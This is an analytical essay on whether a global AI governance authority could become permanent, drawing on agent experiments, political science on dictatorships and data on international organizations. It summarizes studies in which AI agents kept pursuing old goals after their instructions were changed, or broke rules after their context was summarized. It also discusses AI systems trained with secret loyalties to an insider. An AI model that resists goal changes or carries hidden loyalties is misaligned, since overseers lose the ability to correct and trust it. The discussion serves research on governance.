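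The researchers also rewrote the instructions after 15 steps to give the agent the opposite goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. So an agent's record can make it harder to change the agent's policy deliberately, in addition to making accidental changes more likely.

Longer runs give mixed results. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents built video games from scratch, which took hours and around a thousand calls to the model. Another language model judged whether a sample of each agent's actions still served the task. For the three agents whose scores the paper breaks down, between 96.1% (Kimi K3) and 100% (GPT-6 Astra) of the sampled actions did. On the largest tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its original plan fell from 100% to 91.4% towards the end, but nearly all of the unplanned work still served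 the goal. A supervisor who compared its actions only with the plan would have mistaken these changes for drift away from the goal.

Kimi K3 did less well in one case from *GTAGym* (2026), which tests agents inside a commercial video game. Agents can read only a limited amount of text, so their software periodically summarizes the older part of the record. Kimi K3 correctly identified an objective on a rooftop, but after one of these summaries it replaced this with a driving objective, and later its summary left out the original goal. This single case does not show how often such failures occur.

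Some breakdowns are sudden. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that work for long periods, describes a test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) per run. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. Redundancy works well against this sort of failure, because if one agent in ten collapses at an unpredictable moment, the other nine can replace it.

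In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), coding agents could edit their own written values after each round of work. When they could, the gap between the best and worst average scores for the six sets of values was a third as large as when the values were fixed. On a preliminary reading, the value statements also became longer and more specific to the task. The scores measure performance, so the smaller gap does not show that the agents came to want the same things. But the changes in the text suggest that an authority should not let its AI systems amend its charter if it wants the charter to stay general.

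These experiments are weak evidence about an authority that lasts for centuries. The runs lasted hours at most, and several of the models are already out of date. The goals were mostly simple choices between two options, and Arike and colleagues point out that they studied goals given in written instructions, not through training. A founder who wanted a permanent authority would presumably train the goal into the AI system, then test it for years. No experiment tested a whole institution of judges, supervisors and resets. The results could therefore exaggerate the problem, especially since drift on the original test nearly vanished within a year.

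The good results don't establish much either. If the steps were independent, 300 successes in a row, from ten runs of 30 steps, would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 1% per step. An authority that made millions of decisions would need a far lower rate, which hours of testing cannot demonstrate.

### What each defence costs

Resetting an AI system to a tested state removes whatever it learned or stored during use. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) gives this some support. In one experiment, agents with stored memories of past tasks sometimes behaved unsafely, but the same models without memory never did. In another, an agent's safety stayed stable as it gained experience, then collapsed at round 60. *SEABench* (2026) criticizes this work for not showing that the accumulated experience, rather than chance or some other factor, caused the individual failures.

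Resetting an AI system erases what it has learned, including knowledge it needs. *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that an institution could not constantly reset everything and still act competently, so some systems would have to keep their experience. If AI systems can suffer or have interests, repeatedly wiping them might also be a serious wrong. Formation Research even proposes forced restarts as a way to end a lock-in, because the system's goals would revert to an earlier version that no longer fitted the world, and other parties could intervene while it re-established control. An authority could avoid the gap in control by restarting its systems at different times, but the mismatch with a changed world would be harder to avoid.

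Consulting the original version of the judge raises a related problem. A judge from 2040 ruling on a dispute in 2140 must first learn what has happened since, and somebody has to write the briefing. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, shows how much a summary can matter. Chen gave agents a rule, such as not to email anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. In 1,323 runs across seven models, no agent broke the rule while it was in view. After the software had compressed the record into a summary, agents broke it 30% of the time. A language model checked the summaries and found that agents never broke the rule when the summary had kept it. Which model wrote the summary mattered more than which model read it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's, though each figure comes from only 15 runs.

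Reinserting the exact wording of the rule after every summary brought violations back to zero. This supports storing a text and checking it often, but the rules were clear and the requests plainly violated them. An institution can protect its charter this way, but it has no exact original to compare with the briefing about the year 2140, and the judge's ruling depends on both the charter and the briefing.

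Majority votes among differently informed copies are meant to deal with that problem. There is probably enough computing power to do this for important decisions. It is harder to make the copies' errors independent, and the evidence from current models is not very reassuring. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a rule that favoured one value and placed comments in the code that argued for another. When GPT-5 mini's rule was to skip a repeated security check for the sake of speed, and the comments argued for security, all ten runs were breaking the rule by the ninth of twelve tasks. Each run had the tasks in a different order, but a vote among them would still have gone unanimously against the instructions. The agents drifted towards security and privacy, which they seem to value because of their training,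 much more than away from them. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke that particular rule, so a vote among different models might have preserved it.

Using different models only partly solves the problem. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) simulated conversations between artificial people with assigned values. By its strict measure, only 1.9% to 6.4% of them drifted, depending on the model. But the shifts went in the same direction across models, towards values that put survival and security first, and they distorted the overall distribution of values in the simulated society. Errors that share a direction do not cancel out, even when few individuals drift. Copies that coordinated without permission would also not be independent voters.

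The last defence is to stop the authority's AI systems from considering new philosophical arguments, which would make it much less likely to adopt a bad one. Finnveden's ban on AI philosophy would still let a few systems work on technology. Dai doubted that anyone could design a filter to detect every argument that exploits a flaw in the designers' reasoning. He also pointed out that new technology often raises philosophical questions, such as how to use it safely, so it would be difficult to stop philosophical progress while allowing technological progress.

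An authority could go further and halt technological progress. This is the most convincing way to keep its policies fixed, because a world where nothing new happens produces few cases that the founders did not foresee. But people would give up better medicine and greater wealth along with dangerous inventions, and depending on when progress stopped, they might never develop the technology to leave Earth before it becomes uninhabitable. The authority would also have to stop everyone else from thinking about the forbidden subjects, which only a very powerful one could do.

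### The effect on policy fixity

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. The argument seems strongest for an authority in the dominant stage that was willing to stagnate. With no rivals to overtake it, such an authority could reset its systems often, move slowly and ban research.

Before that stage, keeping the goals fixed would require much greater sacrifices. In the human-run stage, people would interpret the charter, and redundancy in the archive would not keep them from reading it differently. In the automated stage, states would still have armies and industry, and they could keep inventing things. An authority that stopped learning would fall behind the technology it was supposed to control, while one that kept learning would risk a shift in its goals. Nobody knows how large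 that risk is, and it might be small enough for the authority's policies to stay recognizable for thousands of years.

Value drift is therefore a good reason to doubt that anyone could guarantee a learning authority's policies would stay fixed, but it is not a good reason to expect them to change soon or for the better. The authority's goals could change in ways nobody chose, or it could become less willing to accept amendments, like the agents that ignored their new instructions. It could also keep all its power while its goals changed.

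## Factions and decay inside the authority: models and the historical record

The methods for keeping an authority's goals fixed assume that whoever runs it wants them fixed, which is doubtful while people run it. A director who wants more power, or a group of officials loyal to one country, can change what the authority does without changing its charter. Skeptics expect such groups to fight over the authority and perhaps break it up, and they can cite many examples from the history of dictatorships.

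### Why rulers depend on insiders

In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered his security forces to disperse protesters in Bucharest. When the protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force. Ceaușescu was under arrest within three days, and his captors executed him and his wife after a summary military trial.

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik uses this case to illustrate one of two problems that every dictator faces, controlling the population. The other is sharing power with allies. Dictators rarely have enough resources to rule alone, so they rely on generals, party officials and established elites. Svolik calls these supporters the ruling coalition. Together with the dictator, they have enough power to guarantee the regime's survival.

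A dictator can use his position to take power from these allies, and no independent authority can make him keep his promises to them. They can deter him only by threatening to overthrow him. Svolik, who published a formal model of this conflict in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009), argues that even a little doubt about whether a rebellion would succeed weakens the threat.

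Suppose, using invented numbers, that the allies' position is worth 10 to them. If the dictator takes part of it, a coup has an 80% chance of restoring all 10, but a failed coup would leave them with nothing. When he takes 1, they can keep the remaining 9 or rebel for an expected 8, so they accept the loss. The dictator is now stronger, and a coup has only a 70% chance of success. He takes another 1, and they accept again because 8 is better than an expected 7. Each theft is too small to be worth a fight, and after several of them the allies can no longer stop him.

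Svolik distinguishes contested autocracies, in which allies can still threaten the leader, from established autocracies, in which they cannot. He expects the shift from contested to established to be rare, but to happen occasionally in every kind of dictatorship. Stalin, for example, took office as first among equals and became an established autocrat. Allies can protect themselves with councils and committees that meet regularly under formal rules, because these make it easier to see what the leader is doing and whether he has broken their agreement to share power. A global AI authority with a governing board and published procedures would give its members the same protection.

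### An example with four blocs

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models which ruling groups last when nobody can make binding promises. Members have varying amounts of power, and in the simplest version any group with more than half of the total can throw out everyone else. A group is stable if no smaller group within it is both strong enough to throw out the rest and stable itself. A single member is always stable, so the modeller can start there and work up to larger groups without circularity.

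Suppose four blocs of countries run a global AI authority and divide its benefits, such as licences and access to its AI systems, in proportion to their power.

| Bloc | Power | Share of benefits with all four blocs | Share after the others expel A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 48% | 0% |
| B | 24 | 24% | 46% |
| C | 20 | 20% | 38% |
| D | 8 | 8% | 15% |

B, C and D have 52 units of power between them, enough to expel A, and all three gain by doing it, with D's share almost doubling. If D sided with A instead, A would have 48 of the remaining 56 units and could drop D at any time.

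The three winners can trust each other, though they have promised nothing. B and C are strong enough to expel D, but B would then have 24 of the remaining 44 units and could expel C, so C refuses. Any other pair would have the same problem, because the stronger partner could then expel the weaker one.

Suppose that B's power grows from 24 to 29, perhaps because its companies develop better AI, while the others' power stays the same. B would then have 29 of the 57 units in an alliance with C and D, which is more than half, so C and D would no longer join it. A, B and C would be stable together, and they would expel D. A modest change in one bloc's power would therefore put the weakest member at risk of expulsion instead of the strongest.

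This gives skeptics some encouragement, since advances in AI could quickly shift power between blocs and upset a seemingly settled arrangement. But in the model, rivals can also stay together without trusting each other. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026), Egorov and Sonin describe research that finds many non-democratic regimes in a balance between factions that cannot defeat one another. Members of an oligarchy may also prefer keeping their benefits to challenging the system. The existence of factions therefore does not show that a regime is about to fall.

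The example assumes that expulsion does the remaining members no harm and leaves the expelled member powerless. Until the dominant stage, a country expelled from a real authority would keep its army and data centres. Expelling a bloc with nearly half the power would turn the authority into an alliance facing a large rival, so B, C and D might prefer to keep A and put up with its demands.

### How authoritarian leaders lost power

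Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it without a constitutional process. He could establish what happened to 303 of them.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
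| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers carried it out, so Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 counts as one. Insiders were still the main danger to leaders who had lasted at least a year.

The figures leave out leaders who died naturally, lost an election or a vote in a ruling body, or handed power to an heir, so they do not mean that a dictator has a 68% chance of losing power to insiders. Egorov and Sonin repeat the 205 and the 303 in their survey, but they take them from Svolik's 2009 article, date them to 1945–2002 and do not mention this restriction.

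A more serious problem for the skeptic is that the table counts leaders, and a regime can survive the loss of its leader. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), recorded 280 autocratic regimes in countries of more than a million people between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime by the formal and informal rules that determine which group supplies leaders and who influences policy. After Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak, from the same inner circle, took over and the regime continued. When the Shah of Iran fell in 1979, clerics took power under quite different rules, so one autocratic regime replaced another.

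Only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. More than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy. According to Geddes and colleagues, using leadership changes to estimate how long regimes last would understate their stability by about half.

Institutions can outlast the regime that controlled them. Iran's army and ministries survived the 1979 revolution, and the clerics used them. If a faction seized a global AI authority and changed who could lead it, that would count as a new regime under Geddes and colleagues' definition. But the authority's inspections would continue, and people outside it might have no more chance of removing it than before.

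### What dictatorships can show about a worldwide body

The comparison with dictatorships is strongest on the central point of Svolik's theory, that dictators and their allies have no independent authority to enforce their agreements. The leaders of a world authority strong enough to defy every state would also lack such an enforcer, so they would have to rely on threats against each other. While humans run the authority, member states could still act as referees.

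But a global authority might not be a dictatorship. If its board replaced directors by vote, those removals would count as constitutional, and Svolik's table contains nothing like them. Voting would also give unhappy insiders a much easier way to remove a director than a coup. Factions would probably compete for committees and appointments, and the authority could change hands without any visible crisis.

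People plotting a coup against a national regime can also hope that other countries will give them money, diplomatic recognition or, if they fail, refuge. Foreign intervention accounts for only 16 cases in the table, but that number leaves out coups that foreigners merely encouraged. Rebels against a truly worldwide authority would have no such outside help.

An AI-run authority in the dominant stage would also lack the outsiders who can bring down a ruler whose own allies cannot. Svolik notes that Saddam Hussein fell to a foreign occupier, Muammar Qaddafi to a popular uprising and Stalin to a stroke, after each had eliminated the threat from his inner circle. Such an authority would have little to fear from any of these. The record of dictatorships is therefore least informative about this kind of authority, which is the kind people fear most.

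### Where the authority might split

The deepest divisions would probably be between national blocs. Officials from member governments would have careers and families at home, and members of a licensing committee could easily end up competing to get licences for their own countries' companies. A bloc might capture the committee without openly challenging the authority.

The permanent staff could also come into conflict with the governing board. The board would control budgets and appointments, but the staff would know far more about the AI systems they inspected. The staff could delay the board's decisions or choose what went into its briefings. They would have this influence only while the board found it hard to replace them.

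If the authority built advanced AI as well as policing it, its researchers and enforcement officers would want different things. The researchers would have the most capable systems and reasons to keep improving them. The officers would depend on those systems to catch violators, but their job would be to shut down dangerous projects, perhaps including the researchers' own. This split could be particularly dangerous because one side might have technology that the authority had forbidden to everyone else.

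Contractors would supply the chips, run the data centres and maintain the monitoring software, so they might have the passwords even though they would have no vote.

Most of these groups would have more to gain by controlling the authority than by abolishing it. Inspectors and contractors want to keep their income, and a bloc that controls licensing has good reason to keep the licensing system. The main exception is a bloc that thinks it could do better with its own AI outside the authority. Internal conflict therefore seems much more likely to change the authority's policies than to end it, unless it leads powerful states to leave.

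### Hanson's argument about rot

An authority with no serious factions might still decay. Robin Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* asks whether a world government would decay the way large software systems do. Programmers add features to a large system and adapt it to new hardware and new customers. These haphazard changes make parts that used to be separate depend on each other, so each new change takes more work, until the system hardly changes at all. Reorganizing the code helps for a while, but programmers almost always end up discarding a large system and writing a new one.

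Hanson thinks legal systems also become more complex and harder to change over time, though a ruler sometimes simplifies them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Napoleon later adapted Justinian's code and spread it across Europe. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones, and empires rise and fall.

Other systems improve with time. Industries with many firms keep innovating, and life on Earth keeps spreading into new environments, even though individual firms and organisms decay, because rivals replace the ones that fail. Industries with very few firms innovate much less, and Hanson blames strict regulation for the rising costs and limited growth of nuclear power. He asks whether global governance is more like many competitors or a single firm. He doesn't claim to know, but an authority with no rivals looks a lot like a single firm.

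Hanson also thinks that without outside competition, members of a world government would be freer to concentrate on internal conflicts and on rent seeking, which means trying to get a larger share of existing wealth without producing more. The planet's diversity would make agreement harder. But the lack of competition would also leave rulers freer to suppress dissent and entrench themselves, so it could contribute to both decay and permanence.

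### Does rot end a body or only make it worse?

Hanson himself cites research in which firms' death rate does not seem to depend on their age, even though older firms grow more slowly. If that is right, a firm can decay for a long time without becoming more likely to disappear. Firms also have competitors and creditors that can put them out of business, which a global authority might not have.

One speaker in *A Brief Chat on World Government*, a dialogue posted online, argues that an organization without rivals declines until it is only just competent enough not to destroy itself. It then can no longer survive two crises at once, so it eventually collapses. This is plausible, but the collapse could take a long time. If two independent kinds of crisis each struck in one year out of twenty, both would strike in the same year about once every 400 years. Crises would coincide more often if one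 could cause the other. A collapse would also be little comfort if it came because the authority had mishandled an AI disaster.

Rot also affects the three meanings of "irreversible" differently. It should weaken the authority's power over outsiders, because a body that cannot update its software or train competent inspectors will overlook some of what outsiders do. It does little to threaten the institution's survival. Hanson's mechanism works against the skeptic on policy fixity, since legal and software systems become harder to change as they decay. An old authority might be unable to repeal a rule that everyone inside it knew to be foolish, because too many other rules depended on it.

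Hanson later wrote in *Beware Competent World Govt* that he had missed "the most worrisome scenario", a world government that is competent but has bad values. His example was a government that used futarchy, his proposal for choosing policies by their predicted effect on an agreed measure of success, and tied it to goals that most people held sacred. If the goals were wrong, a government that was good at achieving them would be worse than one that decayed. Skeptics who rely on decay are in effect assuming that the authority would be badly run.

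### Replacing the insiders with AI

Svolik's account depends on rulers needing other people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this need. Anyone trying to seize or keep power has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and their refusal has been an important check. AI systems doing the same jobs might never refuse. The essay mostly concerns national governments and AI companies, but a global authority could also replace people with AI once it reached the automated stage.

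AI could also help with a problem that Egorov and Sonin describe. Competent subordinates are more likely to betray a dictator, so dictators tend to choose loyal but incompetent ones and end up poorly informed. An aligned AI could be both competent and loyal. It could also remove some of the decay by rewriting tangled regulations and old software far more cheaply than human staff could. Hanson's observation that reorganizing software only helps for a while is based on software maintained by expensive human programmers, and nobody knows whether it would still apply.

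In an extreme example from his Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him very closely, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. MacAskill thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference.

### Control of the AI as the new prize

Some human insiders would remain in the automated stage who could retrain the AI systems, replace them or give them orders. In the example with four blocs, power would then depend on who had that access, and the same bargaining would start again among a much smaller group.

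A smaller group makes coups harder for most people but easier for a few. If machines do the fighting, a general can no longer stage a coup by recruiting dozens of officers, but an engineer with access to the right system might not need to recruit anyone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about secret loyalties, in which someone trains an AI system to appear to serve its institution while serving that person instead. Such a system could pass the loyalty on to successors it helps to train. Contractors and research staff would be well placed to try this, so the risk of a takeover by insiders might rise during automation before it fell.

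Such a coup would put new people in charge of a body that no longer needed anyone's consent. It would refute the claim that the authority's policies were fixed, but the authority's power over everyone else would be as hard to challenge as before, and the new leaders might be worse than the old ones.

The founders could try to leave factions nothing to capture by giving nobody the ability to redirect the AI, as in MacAskill's recipe for a constitution that AI enforces. But then the authority could not correct a mistake in the constitution or in the AI's training. Keeping a way to correct such mistakes would give factions something to fight over.

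Copies of one mind might also fight each other, a possibility that MacAskill's example leaves out. If Stalin mainly wanted to carry out a programme, his copies could cooperate, since it would not matter which of them was in charge. But if he wanted to hold power personally, each member of a Politburo of Stalins would want to purge the others, and Svolik's problem of power-sharing would return in full. The copies might predict each other well enough to agree on a truce, or they might strike early because each knew what the others were planning, but nobody has been able to test this on a human mind.

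This objection is stronger against a ruler who copies himself than against an authority that uses AI judges. Developers could try to give the judges a goal that does not refer to any particular judge, so that no copy had a personal stake in winning. The copies might still disagree about what the charter required, and whoever controlled the resets and majority votes that *AGI and Lock-in* proposes would have a lot of influence.

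Factions are therefore a strong reason to expect change while humans run the authority, and a weaker one once AI does, unless they can prevent that transition. Officials and member governments who expected AI to make them unnecessary would have a motive to resist automation while the authority still needed them. But the authority could automate a little at a time, starting with translation and paperwork, then inspections, and only much later the use of force. In Svolik's model, the allies lose their power through small seizures, none of which justifies a rebellion, and each step toward automation might look just as minor. Formal rules about which jobs AI may take over, and regular reports on who can give it orders, would make it easier for officials and governments to notice their loss of power in time to resist.

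## Dependence on member states: the record of international organizations

Governments that think they are losing control of an international authority can stop funding it, keep its inspectors out, or leave. The League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, had 58 members at its peak and only 23 when it dissolved in April 1946. Skeptics expect a global AI authority to depend on its members just as much. States have founded and abandoned hundreds of international organizations since 1815, which gives a long record for testing this expectation.

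### How often international organizations end

The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced 561 intergovernmental organizations that states founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. She left out bodies that other organizations had created. An organization counted as dead if it had formally closed, merged with another, given way to a successor, or shown no activity for more than ten years. By 2015, 218 (39%) were dead. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) reports a similar proportion for the Correlates of War dataset, from which she started, with 200 of its 534 organizations terminated.

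| How the organization ended | Number |
|---|---|
| A successor with a different mandate or membership replaced it | 61 |
| Its members dissolved it | 58 |
| It lapsed into inactivity | 48 |
| It merged with another organization or joined one | 40 |
| Its founding treaty expired | 4 |

The rows add up to 211, so the breakdown leaves out seven deaths. In 101 cases, another organization took over at least some of the work. For example, the UN's refugee agency continued much of the work of the International Refugee Organization, which closed in 1952. An AI authority that ended this way might pass its records, inspectors and licensing powers to a new body that was just as hard for outsiders to remove. Only about a fifth of the 561 organizations clearly ended without a merger or a successor.

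The organizations that died lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them died within two decades of founding. The average excludes organizations that survived, so it isn't the lifespan of a typical organization. Of the 24 organizations that states founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015.

A worldwide AI authority would have several traits associated with survival in international organizations. European regional organizations were about seven times as likely to end as global ones, and organizations with many members were also less likely to end. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, cite research in which bodies with large secretariats were less likely to die because they coped better with outside pressure. Security organizations had the worst survival record, although that result is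 statistically significant only if a body that passes its work to a successor counts as surviving. Technical organizations survived well, and those that ended often had successors. An AI authority could reasonably be classed as either a security or a technical organization.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's later article, *What kills international organisations?*, identifies outside shocks as a leading immediate cause of organizations ending. In the 1940s, 29% of existing organizations ended, compared with 5% in the 1980s. If Chesterman is right that major institutions are created in crises, an AI authority might be safe from dissolution until the next crisis.

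### Surviving without working

An organization can also survive without doing much. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) uses data from 1948 to 2013 to sort each of 70 organizations into one of three categories for each year. All 70 had a secretariat and aimed at free trade among their members.

- *Alive*: it held at least one meeting, and its members traded at least as much with each other as a standard economic model would predict from factors such as their wealth, distance and common language.
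- *Zombie*: it still had meetings or some other recorded activity, but its members traded less than the model predicted.
- *Dead*: the *Yearbook of International Organizations* did not list it, or listed it as inactive.

About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. These are proportions across many years, so the 10% is not comparable with Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 39%, which is the share of organizations that had ended by 2015.

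The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body, stopped meeting in 1994 when Libya refused to take its turn as president. Its members next met in full in 2012, after the Arab Spring. The union still existed in the meantime, but it could not have made any member do anything.

Trade is a crude measure of whether an organization works. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little on trade but built what many observers regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. Gray acknowledges that this measure can miss such successes and, in a later brief for the United Nations University, instead compares an organization's meetings and activities with its own past record.

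Gray argues that organizations become zombies when they cannot attract good staff or make their own decisions. Gray estimated how attractive jobs at each secretariat were by using the extra pay that the US State Department gives its employees for living in a difficult city. Organizations in harder cities were more likely to be zombies, and those with more independent secretariats were more likely to be alive. Location would not be a problem for an AI authority in Geneva, but it would have to compete with AI companies for the same engineers.

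International organizations that still exist but barely function, known as zombies, lend some support to the fear that an AI authority would exist forever. They are also evidence against the fear that its power could not be challenged, since an organization that cannot get its members to attend meetings cannot rule them.

### What happens when members leave

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) uses news archives and other records to count 488 exits from international organizations since 1914, across 198 countries and 534 organizations. The count includes forced suspensions as well as voluntary withdrawals. There were 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, and the rate has not risen recently. About half of the states that withdrew eventually rejoined. By some calculations, states carry out about 10% of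 their threats to leave.

Their 2024 article tests whether withdrawals cause international organizations to die, using data on 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014, extended to 2020. It counts an organization as dead if its membership fell below three states, it held no plenary meeting for ten years, or it closed its secretariat. On average, a withdrawal did not change the risk of death, and even the departure of a larger group of states had no strong association with it. Losing a founding member did raise the risk. Losing an economically powerful member was associated with survival, possibly because the shock led to reforms or because the remaining members agreed with each other more.

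An earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, reported that the risk of an organization's death rose as more members left. The published article did not confirm this, so the effect of mass withdrawal seems to depend on the data and the method. The draft also reported that one in six withdrawals preceded the organization's death. That figure alone cannot show that withdrawals cause deaths, because many of these organizations might have ended anyway.

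One state's departure can lead others to leave even when the organization survives. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight other states had followed by 2017. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that further exits are more likely when a powerful state leaves first, although most exits do not lead to others.

Leaving or threatening to leave can also change an organization's policies. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, but stayed after negotiating lower costs. It left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, under President Reagan and returned in 2003, partly because the agency had cut its budget and overhauled its hiring. These cases are limited evidence against the view that an organization's policies become fixed, since exit alone rarely brings about deep change.

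It is unclear whether organizations with more authority drive more members away. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite one study that found more withdrawals from such organizations and another that found no relationship. Their own tests also found none. None of these organizations could have shut down a member's data centres, so an AI authority with that power would be well outside the range of this evidence.

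### What members can withhold

An international organization typically needs its members for money, access to territory, staff, legal force and, in some cases, military enforcement. States have withheld each of these, often while remaining members.

Gray describes how members of an organization that cannot meet its ambitions stop paying their dues and send fewer and less important delegates, until it can no longer hire staff or hold meetings that matter. Large organizations also have funding problems. For example, the United States has paid its dues to the UN and some of its agencies late or not at all.

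North Korea expelled inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency in December 2002 and announced the next month that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. It tested a nuclear device in 2006. The treaty and the agency survived, but they had lost their power over the state they most needed to restrain.

Iran showed that a state can reduce inspectors' access in stages without leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In February 2021 it stopped applying an agreement that had given IAEA inspectors wider rights. It removed surveillance cameras in 2022 and barred several experienced inspectors in 2023. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, it passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. At each stage, inspectors knew less about the activities they were supposed to check.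 A government could use the same tactics against an AI authority by letting inspectors visit one data centre and keeping them out of another.

The United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which reviewed rulings in trade disputes. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear new appeals, so one member had disabled part of the organization without leaving it.

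The International Criminal Court can issue arrest warrants, but it has no police and relies on states to carry them out. Mongolia, a member, did not arrest Vladimir Putin on the court's warrant when he visited in September 2024. An AI authority that revoked a company's licence would similarly need a national court or police force to close the company's data centre.

Under the UN Charter, states were to sign agreements that would place forces at the Security Council's disposal. No state has ever signed one, so the Council has to ask governments for troops each time it needs them.

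### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The United States has recently tested how much international organizations depend on a powerful member. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2025) describes a February 2025 order that required a review of every intergovernmental organization the United States belonged to. The country has since left the World Health Organization, and its third departure from UNESCO is due to take effect on 31 December 2026. In January 2026 President Trump announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the UN.

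The list is less drastic than its length makes it seem. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations and that only a handful of them are on the list. The other entries are mostly forums, funds and programmes, and a few have no member states. The United States is staying in the UN, where it has a veto on the Security Council, and in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes. Some of the planned withdrawals may never happen, because most organizations require a waiting period and a later administration could reverse the decision.

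The pattern suggests that whether powerful states stay in an international body depends on whether they can control it. Skeptics who expect the United States to abandon a global AI authority should therefore consider how much control the country would have over it. If the United States had a veto, it might have little reason to leave.

When a powerful state leaves an organization, the others may agree to more without it. After the American departure from the WHO, the remaining members agreed on a pandemic treaty. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas doubt that they could have agreed on one as broad and binding if the United States had taken part, though the treaty may cover less of the world and the WHO has lost American money and knowledge. An AI authority without the United States might likewise adopt stricter rules but have no power over many of the most important AI companies.

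### Chips and the machines that make them

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explain that the average withdrawal does little damage mainly because most of the organizations in these datasets could replace a departing member's contribution. An AI authority might be unable to do so, because a few places control the supply of advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan. American firms design most AI processors, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory they use.

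Governments already use their control over strategic inputs. The Dutch government, for example, has refused to license exports of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines to China. Chesterman writes that states still have formidable power over strategic inputs, markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves. But he also argues that a few private firms make many of the important decisions about advanced AI, including what to build and when to release it. An authority would depend on those firms too, and governments could help or hinder it by controlling them.

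Chip supply is concentrated in a few countries, which gives their governments far more leverage than a member of an international organization usually has. If the Netherlands, Taiwan or the United States stopped cooperating, an authority that ran its own AI would have to rely on the chips it already had. Those chips would keep working for years, so the authority would not shut down quickly, but it would fall behind anyone still buying new ones. The suppliers of chipmaking machines have further leverage because the machines need spare parts and specialist servicing.

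The same concentration of chip production makes most other members less important. An authority backed by the chip producers could refuse to supply chips to a country that left, and it might lose little if a country with no chip industry stopped paying its dues. The record of international organizations therefore probably understates the leverage that a few states would have over an AI authority and overstates the leverage of the rest.

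Taiwan has no seat at the UN, and China would presumably oppose its joining a new UN agency. An authority on the UN model could therefore lack Taiwan as a formal member, even though it would depend on Taiwan more than on any other place.

### What automation would change

Some forms of dependence would end in the automated stage, but others would last as long as states held the armies and industry.

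| What the authority needs | What automation changes | What would end the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and expertise | AI replaces seconded officials and scarce engineers | Automation itself, if the authority can trust its AI |
| Money | Wages fall, but chips and electricity still cost money | Income that members cannot block |
| Access to territory | AI can analyse satellite images and power use from outside | The means to enter a site without permission |
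| Chips and energy | Little, and the authority probably needs more of both | Its own chip factories and power stations, on land it controls |
| Legal and military force | AI can draft orders and plan operations, but states carry them out | Its own police or military force |

A government could not weaken an automated authority by recalling its officials or blocking appointments, as the United States did at the WTO. Nor could the authority become what Gray calls a zombie through poor recruitment. But it would depend on a smaller number of physical inputs instead of many replaceable people, and a government can stop a shipment of chips more easily than it can persuade thousands of employees to quit.

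Legal ownership of these inputs would not make the authority independent of member states. If it owned a chip factory in the Netherlands, Dutch police could still close the factory. The authority would also need to control the land and everything the factory depended on, including power, water, chemicals and replacement parts. It would need all of these at once, because a member state could use any one it still controlled as leverage.

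Even some force of its own has not always protected an international body. The European Commission of the Danube, which states set up in 1856 to regulate shipping on the lower river, had its own ships, police and courts. It adapted to Germany's defeat in the First World War, but it did not have enough force to resist the states around it, and it ended in 1939 when the balance of power in the region shifted against its Western members.

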